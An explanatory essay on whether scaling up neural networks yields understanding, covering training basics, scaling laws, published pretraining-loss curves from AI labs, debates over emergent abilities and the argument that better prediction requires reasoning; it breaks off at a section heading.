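# The Scaling Hypothesis: Can Finding More Patterns Substitute for Understanding?

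## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and what would count as understanding?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained with simple methods become generally intelligent given enough parameters, data and computing power. The idea is old, but most of its current supporters adopted it after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples although nobody had designed it to do so. Hardly anyone disputes that such systems find patterns in data, including patterns that people miss. People disagree about whether finding patterns, at any scale, amounts to understanding or can substitute for it.

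### How a network learns

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. An article in the AI news outlet Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, compares them to knobs that set the strength of the connections between units. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and no engineer chose their values by hand.

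*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how neural networks are usually trained. The parameters start at random values. The network makes a prediction about a training example, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters in response. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and test the network on examples it hasn't seen, because a network can score well on familiar examples just by memorising them.

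A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "the cat jumped on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and most of the internet can be used for training. The loss is the model's average surprise. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives one bit. The average over unseen text is called the cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity expresses the same measurement as a number of equally likely options. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, put GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2 at a perplexity of about 10. This means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely tokens, which is a loss of about 3.3 bits.

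The network converts the text into long lists of numbers, which each layer recodes on the way to a prediction. These numbers are the network's representation of the input, and they determine which distinctions it can draw. If two chess positions produce the same numbers at some layer, and nothing carries the difference around that layer, later layers cannot tell them apart. Training shapes the representations along with the predictions that depend on them; programmers do not supply a list of concepts. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that researchers who look inside language models find far more conceptual features than there are units, because the networks compress several concepts into overlapping patterns of activity.

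All this describes pretraining, the first and broadest stage. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simplified recipe for modern AI: build a large computer, use it to pretrain a predictor on a huge body of data, then apply other techniques to draw out the predictor's latent abilities. Reinforcement learning is one of those techniques. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. Each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the text the model works from. GPT-3 learned tasks from examples in that text, without any change to its parameters.

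Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers, typically by having it write out a long chain of intermediate steps first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this practice had spread to multiple developers. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage summarised in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concluded that the company's progress in between must have come almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. Anyone who credits that progress to scaling therefore has to specify what was scaled up.

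### Strong and weak forms

The hypothesis comes from connectionism, an approach to AI that looks for intelligence in large numbers of simple connected units that change with experience. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusted the strength of its own connections. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand. For example, researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. As the Transformer article points out, the program lacked any expertise the doctors could not put into words.

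*The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019), is the best-known account of why hand-written knowledge lost to general methods. It describes the same course of events in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the problem into a program, which helped for a while and then stopped helping, and the breakthrough came from people who applied far more computation to a general method. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.

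Sutton's lesson claims less than the scaling hypothesis, though the two are often confused. In it, he recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper, but he does not predict that either will be enough for general intelligence. He also wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," a standard that fits poorly with models trained on human writing.

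Gwern went further in 2020. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that works fairly uniformly across different kinds of input, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data." Nobody has to design a module for logic or planning. If the hypothesis is right, these abilities arise because past a certain point a network cannot reduce its error further without them. Powerful networks would then be weak networks made larger, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Gwern had been highly sceptical of the idea when first encountering it in 2004, and said it had smacked of numerology.

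*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a critic's essay, allows the scaling hypothesis to include a somewhat different architecture or even some extra ingredient. Gwern's 2020 essay had already gone beyond text prediction. It imagined a network a hundred times the size, trained on video and other data as well as text, serving as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent that practised thousands of tasks. On this reading, the hypothesis covers reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, provided that they too are general methods that improve with computing power, which makes it more plausible but also harder to refute.

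Many prominent researchers reject the scaling hypothesis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called scaling a "speculative and unproven hypothesis" in a *New York Times* article quoted by Mind Matters (2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once among the hypothesis's firmest believers, now describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, followed by another age of research.

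Writers use the phrase "weak scaling hypothesis" for two unrelated claims. Gwern used it for the view that the AI lab DeepMind held around 2020, that scale matters a great deal but researchers must first find the right algorithms, piece by piece, roughly as the mammalian brain has them. Researchers can then scale up each piece, and a machine with the general intelligence of a rat would only need to be made larger to match a human. Someone who holds this view may be as confident as Gwern that human-level machines are coming.

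Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law, a particular kind of smooth curve, as the computation used in training increases. The strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider the weak hypothesis easy to test, since the curve could flatten, but uninteresting on its own. They consider the strong hypothesis important but unfalsifiable in its current form, because its supporters do not specify which abilities will appear or when.

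Supporters largely concede the factual part of this criticism. Asked in an imaginary dialogue what larger models would learn, Gwern replied "I don't know", and OpenAI later wrote that nobody could have told in advance which capabilities would arrive at which level of perplexity. Still, it seems too harsh to call Gwern's version unfalsifiable. If models kept getting larger and better at prediction for a long time but their behaviour grew no more sophisticated, that would count heavily against it. But it gives no timetable, so the absence of a single ability at a given date is only weak evidence against it.

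### Four meanings of understanding

Much of the argument about whether these systems understand anything arises because people mean different things by "understand". In the least demanding sense, a system understands a subject if it reliably gives correct answers to new questions about it, including out-of-distribution questions, which differ in kind from those it trained on. An examiner can check this without knowing how the system works.

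Others want to know what produces the answers. For them, a system understands a subject when it has and uses an internal model of it, a structure that mirrors how the subject works. A system may instead use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers over some range without capturing the general rule. Good answers do not settle which of the two a system has. Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, uses Gold's theorem, a result about learning from examples, to make this point. For a rich enough class of possible rules, a learner that sees only correct examples may have no guarantee of settling on the exact rule behind them. Krishnan takes language models to be a giant demonstration of this, because they arrive at some program that fits the data, though not necessarily the one people had in mind.

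In a more demanding sense, understanding means the ability to form new concepts when the old ones fail. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon general AI will arrive, treats the ability to come up with ideas independently as what people are asking about when they ask whether general intelligence is near. Understanding can also mean conscious or meaningful thought, as when a person means something by a sentence and is aware of doing so. There is no agreed test for this last sense.

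A student can pass an arithmetic exam without understanding addition. Suppose the exam asks only for sums of two two-digit numbers. There are 8,100 such pairs, and a student with an extraordinary memory could memorise all the answers, get full marks and still not know how to work out 347 + 586. A network could do the same. Gwern guesses that it can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need.

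Another student estimates the answer and works out only the last digit exactly. For 347 + 586, the student estimates "about 930", works out that the answer ends in 3, and correctly gets 933. This student does well on new sums but goes wrong whenever the estimate is a little too far off. Only the pattern of mistakes would reveal that the student lacks the general rule. A student who has learned to add column by column and carry has that rule and can add numbers of any length.

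If the class has met only the counting numbers, the student who carries can't use that skill to find 3 − 5, because no counting number is the answer. Somebody had to invent negative numbers, and a person can understand addition flawlessly without ever doing so. As for conscious thought, a pocket calculator's circuits follow the carrying rule to add numbers it has never processed before, yet few people suppose that the sum means anything to the calculator. The blog Deep Dish makes a related point about an old Casio, which solves problems well but feels wrong to call intelligent. Conversely, a child may know that adding means putting two heaps together and still fail the exam.

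### Three positions

The skeptic view is that machine learning, however large, does not and cannot truly think or understand. It mainly takes understanding to mean conscious or meaningful thought. On this view, if a network only transforms numbers whose meaning people supply, better answers don't show that it understands. Some skeptics also deny that networks contain internal models, which can be tested. Kelly cites circuits that keep track of who or what a long text is about, and others that carry out something functionally like reasoning by analogy, as grounds for thinking that "pattern matching" describes these systems poorly. Such findings can't refute the purely philosophical version, but that version predicts very little about what machines will do. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* recalls that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking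 whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. Proving that a submarine doesn't swim would not protect anyone from it. LeCun and Sutskever are not skeptics in this sense, because they doubt a particular method and are trying to build thinking machines by other means.

On the fixed-representation view, scaling finds more patterns in the terms a network already has but does not supply fundamentally new terms. Understanding, in this sense, means forming new concepts. *Creativity Beyond the Manifold*, a forum post, takes this view, arguing that language models can form intermediate representations and search widely among them but cannot influence the geometry of the space they search. Sarah Constantin's 2023 essay *Why I am not an AI doomer* gives the example of a chess program trained on one format for recording the game, which could not generally transfer its knowledge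 to another format. A reader objected that one can easily attach a vision network and have the program play from pictures of the board. Another replied that this makes two systems with a translator between them, and that the chess program still has only its original terms.

The view has to be stated carefully, because training does create representations that were absent from the random network at the start. Its defenders must show that this process ends, leaving the network with only the concepts implicit in its data. Constantin has since given up much of the 2023 argument, and in *Rethinking AI* expects the industry to create "bona fide 'minds'" sooner or later. Much of this change of mind, though, was about the industry, which proved willing to pay for unfashionable and expensive approaches, rather than about what scaling alone can do. Constantin still holds that mastery of the physical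 world requires interacting with it.

The doom view is that large-scale pattern-finding leads to human-level and then greater intelligence, and that catastrophe is a likely result. This requires reliable performance on new cases, including making plans and getting them carried out against opposition. It does not require consciousness, but it may require new concepts if the system is to outdo human science and not just speed it up. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* starts its case for worry from humans' outstanding ability to steer the world towards their goals, and argues that a later general intelligence need not share the limits of present language models. Someone who reasons this way can doubt the scaling hypothesis and still fear catastrophe.

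A system that performs well is not necessarily dangerous. Deep Dish defines intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of problems and distinguishes it from agency, the pursuit of one's own goals; a chatbot is highly intelligent in this sense but does nothing until someone gives it a task. One reader of Constantin's 2023 essay replied that a system doesn't need to start with a goal, because sooner or later a prompt will call for goal-directed behaviour and the system will supply it. Another reader pointed out that if a task requires agency, a system without any will just do the task badly.

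## What has scaling delivered so far?

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured each one's loss on text it hadn't seen. The losses fell along smooth curves. As long as neither data nor computing power ran short, loss depended on size like this:

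L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N₀ is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their measurements. They found the same kind of formula, called a power law, for the number of training tokens, D, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the computation used in training, C, with an exponent of 0.050. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model started with a million or a billion. The network's layout, such as whether it had a few wide layers or many narrow ones, made little difference within broad limits.

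Gwern's 2020 essay works with the formula that GPT-3's developers fitted to their own models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

This formula gives the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much compute would cut the loss by roughly 10%, to 1.55, because 10^(−0.048) is about 0.895. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048), or nearly two million, times as much compute.

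Kaplan and colleagues also asked how a lab should divide a growing budget between a larger network and more text. They favoured size. Given ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer, which was that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula has a separate term for each:

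L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the loss from having too small a network, and the term with D is the loss from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. No predictor can get below it, because a sentence can often continue in several ways and the preceding text does not determine which one the writer will choose.

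DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, so the shortage of data added about five times as much to its loss as the shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, and it did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, an improvement that would otherwise have taken more compute.

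### Ord's paradox

Some people find these curves thrilling and others find them dismal. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that both reactions make sense. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Gwern's slightly smaller exponent raises the figure to nearly two million. Data has to grow as the 11th power of accuracy and parameters as the 13th. In computer science, methods that people regard as practical rarely need resources that grow faster than the third power.

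In the same essay, Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the GPT-3 formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss by only 18%, yet each model was clearly far better than the last. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive per year but poor for the money spent. The labs could multiply their spending by thousands because they started from small budgets. A system that could replace more than half of human labour would also repay a very large training bill.

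Part of the paradox comes from treating zero loss as the goal. If E, the irreducible loss in Hoffmann's formula, is real, then only the loss above it can be reduced. The formula implies that when a lab splits its compute C optimally between model size and data, this excess loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). Halving the excess therefore takes about 90 times the compute, rather than a million times. Ord noticed that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and took this as a sign of even worse scaling, but an irreducible loss would produce the same bend. Ord's point that progress takes a lot of compute still holds, but it is misleading to picture labs using ever more compute for almost no improvement.

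Ord is surely right that a small fall in loss can matter a great deal. How much it matters depends on what the model can do afterwards, which a scaling law does not predict.

### OpenAI's loss record

For several years the leading labs treated the later points on their loss curves as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its curve from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test data is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held back from training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses cannot be compared with GPT-3's loss of 1.73.

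GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning well. What the post calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce the mathematical results that a later section discusses. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

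The curve continues to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and to an unreleased model from November. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Other companies soon published figures. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released a curve that starts with the first Claude in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November has a sharply lower loss and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A measurement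 quirk at OpenAI could hardly have produced the same trend at Anthropic.

OpenAI acknowledges in its post that the measure has several weaknesses. Labs train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Predicting OpenAI's code has little practical use in itself, and the score matters only because lower scores seem to come with greater abilities. The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the score can go, and as models approach that limit, progress will look slower on the graph even if each small step brings a larger gain in intelligence.

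Outsiders raised two more doubts. The held-out test set is small, and Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same code into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the code just as well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its curve understates how much prediction improved at that point. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting loss per byte of text in future, which would remove the problem.

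### Why loss stood still while abilities grew

OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 mainly because the company kept the same pretrained network and trained it further. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4o was the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that reinforcement learning and other later training drove 18 months of improvement.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, shows this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI. He compares loss with a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

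| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Anthropic's models showed a smaller rise, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but came third, behind o1 and o3, which had gone through heavy reinforcement learning to reason step by step. The fair test of whether better prediction brings more ability is to compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, since neither model had this training. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher. Prediction training and reinforcement learning both helped, and in those years reinforcement learning helped more.

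Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found the same shift across the industry. The best score rose by about 14 points a year once reasoning models had appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around then on three of four measures. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, some of the gains from this kind of training are narrower than the overall index suggests. However, Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computing power that models began to use at the same time.

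### The reported end of scaling

During the flat years, many people decided that scaling had failed. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that the latest large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's model, then known as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

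The loss figures support some of the disappointment. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, says that GPT-4.5 was a tenfold step up in scale from GPT-4. The GPT-3 formula predicts that this would cut loss by 10%, but on OpenAI's numbers the cut was just under 4%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the formula came from a different kind of text and the new tokenizer may hide some of the improvement. Still, these figures don't suggest that GPT-4.5 improved more than the formula predicted.

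Scaling can still improve models when the return is poor, and the labs had ordinary reasons to hold back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to keep to the earlier trend. Such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Large models are also expensive to use. SemiAnalysis said at the time that Anthropic had successfully trained a model called Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of selling it, used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

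Transformer concluded that pretraining had paused and would resume. It had resumed by 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last.

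Some of the sevenfold speed-up came from OpenAI returning to work it had set aside, since it spent much of the earlier period building on one base model. If those years had been normal, computing power alone could not plausibly have produced the speed-up. Epoch AI estimated that compute for pretraining grew fourfold a year across the field. A lab growing at that rate would have to raise its growth to 4^7, or about 16,000-fold a year, to make loss fall seven times as fast by compute alone.

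### Scale and better methods

A curve of loss against time combines the effects of larger computers, better data and better algorithms. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each point, so we can't use its record to confirm or refute a scaling law. The post attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

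Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of the models below 10^26 were the most capable available when they were released. Ord's essay gives a figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, from 2023. These Claude models therefore used less than five times GPT-4's compute, and by the GPT-3 formula, five times the compute cuts the loss by only about 7%. Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to these models must have come from something other than more training compute.

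According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute.

Several groups have estimated how much better methods contribute, usually by measuring how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Ord cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of a threefold saving per year. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about sixfold. They treated each benchmark score as the joint result of the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them place models on a common scale even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark. If the saving had been sixfold every year from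 early 2023 to late 2026, a model trained with GPT-4's compute at the end of that period would match one trained with several hundred times as much at the start.

Estimates of "algorithmic" progress usually include gains from better training data. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes an attempt to separate the two. The study used the publicly known training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 to compare the effect of improvements in architecture and learning procedure with the effect of the data. Data accounted for most of the progress. The experiments were fairly small, and the largest labs may have unpublished techniques that work only at large scale.

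Ord objects that better algorithms don't make the scaling curve less steep. They cut the compute needed at every point by the same factor, so the next improvement still takes a huge multiple of the compute. This seems right for most known improvements. But reductions that compound every year greatly increase what a lab can build by a given date, and the pace of improvement may be rising. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. METR believed that much of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research.

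The recent record doesn't contradict the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which allows that cleverer methods might reach the same results sooner. But if most of the recent gains came from better data and algorithms, they are weak evidence that size alone would have produced them. They support something closer to Sutton's lesson, in which general methods work best and people keep improving them.

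Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling alone would stop producing progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, and suggests that much of the recent progress comes from attaching symbolic tools to language models, such as programs that run code or check answers. That may well explain much of the improvement in programming, the subject of his post, but it can't explain the loss curves. OpenAI measures loss on the pretrained network alone, which has no tools while it predicts the next token, and that loss fell faster in 2026 than it had for years. If "pure scaling" means adding computing power and changing nothing else, Marcus has a reasonable case that nobody has shown it to be enough. If it means pretraining larger and better predictors, the 2026 results are evidence against the claim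 that it has stopped working.

Sutskever's claim that an age of research has followed the age of scaling is better supported, since Kaplan and McCandlish both credit research more than raw compute. However, much of that research went into improving pretraining, which was the focus of Sutskever's age of scaling, and it led to some of the largest gains on record.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

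Scaling laws describe loss, but people mostly care about abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one of their examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no short sums right, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The strong scaling hypothesis leads one to expect such jumps. They also worry people, because a dangerous ability could arrive without warning.

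Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per token, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Accuracy per token has climbed steadily, but on a graph of correct answers the ability seems to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gave partial credit. With partial credit, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly.

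This explains many of the jumps well, but they are still important. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that is 95% correct may do nothing at all, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone tracking accuracy per token could have anticipated the ability, but only after working out which smooth quantity to track.

Even then, loss is an imperfect guide, because two models with the same loss could score differently on a multiple-choice test. A model's answer on such a test is the option it gives the highest probability. Its score therefore depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options listed, while its loss depends only on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next in a text.

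Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found jumps in performance that remained when answers could earn partial credit. They compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and plotted performance against loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, however they were scored. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size. OpenAI similarly ties new abilities in its own models to levels of loss, but its account rests on a handful of models that differ in many other ways. As Mowshowitz objected, everything about these models was improving over time, so a fall in loss alongside a rise in mathematical ability doesn't show that one caused the other.

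In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell doubt that any of this should be called emergence. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system with many parts comes to be describable in simpler terms at a higher level, as a gas with countless molecules can be described by a law about pressure and temperature. A sudden rise in test scores doesn't show this, and showing it would require finding a new and simpler organisation inside the network. They add that intelligence involves doing more with less, which doesn't fit well with systems that improve by consuming more resources.

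Recent results also suggest two more precise versions of the strong hypothesis that could easily have turned out false, which answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that nobody could falsify it. The first is that, of two models with the same later training, the one with the lower loss will be more capable overall, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are consistent with this. The second, following Du and colleagues, is that models with equal loss will have roughly equal abilities before any further training.

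Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is bolder and much harder to check. It specifies a level of loss but no abilities, so almost any impressive result at about the right time could count in its favour. OpenAI could make the forecast testable by publishing, before its models reach that range, which problems it expects them to start solving and which it expects to remain out of reach.

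## Why might better prediction require understanding?

Models with lower loss have generally turned out better at mathematics and programming, even though loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis explain this with an argument that Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. People constantly write text that relies on logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world, so a model that learns to predict this text well enough must learn those things too.

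### From letters to reasoning

Gwern describes the course of training in bits per character. (The losses in the previous section were per token, and a token averages four or five characters.) Gwern's figures are only illustrative and come from experience with small networks that read one character at a time.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
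| 3–4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Pronouns, genres, and text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Human performance, by Gwern's estimate |

The sequence starts at 8 bits because a character stored as one byte has 256 possible values, and log₂ 256 = 8. The model learns letter frequencies quickly, since every line of text contains evidence about them. Words take longer, because a particular word may not appear even once in a dozen passages. After that, the model improves by learning which words tend to appear together. Once "Jefferson" has appeared, "Washington" becomes more likely, and if a W follows, the model can assign a high probability to "ashington". At about 2 bits it writes sentences like "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it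 sometimes swaps the two names.

From then on, errors are rarer and depend on text further back. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character when averaged over the 73-character sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the loss. Other errors, such as a story calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

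Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can improve only by getting the remaining cases right, and many of them require reasoning about causes or about what other people are thinking. Gwern compares this to human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs, and people differ mainly in rare choices, but a single one of those can send someone to prison. A small average improvement can therefore matter a great deal if it falls on those choices. OpenAI expects larger leaps near the floor of its loss curve for the same reason.

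Critics of self-driving cars and language models often say that only genuine reasoning can cope with the endless variety of rare cases. If they are right, a model that copes with those cases must be reasoning.

Sutskever gave a well-known example in Greenberg's podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose a model has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts the next word well must have understood something significant about the plot. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. He said such a model might also work out what someone wiser than any real person would say. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues that predictors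 can exceed the people they predict, and a later section discusses his argument.

The detective example is not decisive, because a model can improve its guess about the culprit without following the clues. If the novel has eight suspects, a random guess gives a loss of three bits. A model might have learned that the culprit usually appears early and attracts little suspicion. If this narrows the field to two suspects, the loss falls to one bit. Even the full three bits average only 0.000006 bits per character in a novel with 500,000 characters of text, so a low average loss is almost no evidence that the model can solve the crime. Sutskever called the argument intuitive, and acknowledged that understanding is a nebulous concept while success at guessing the next word is easy to measure.

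### Prediction as compression

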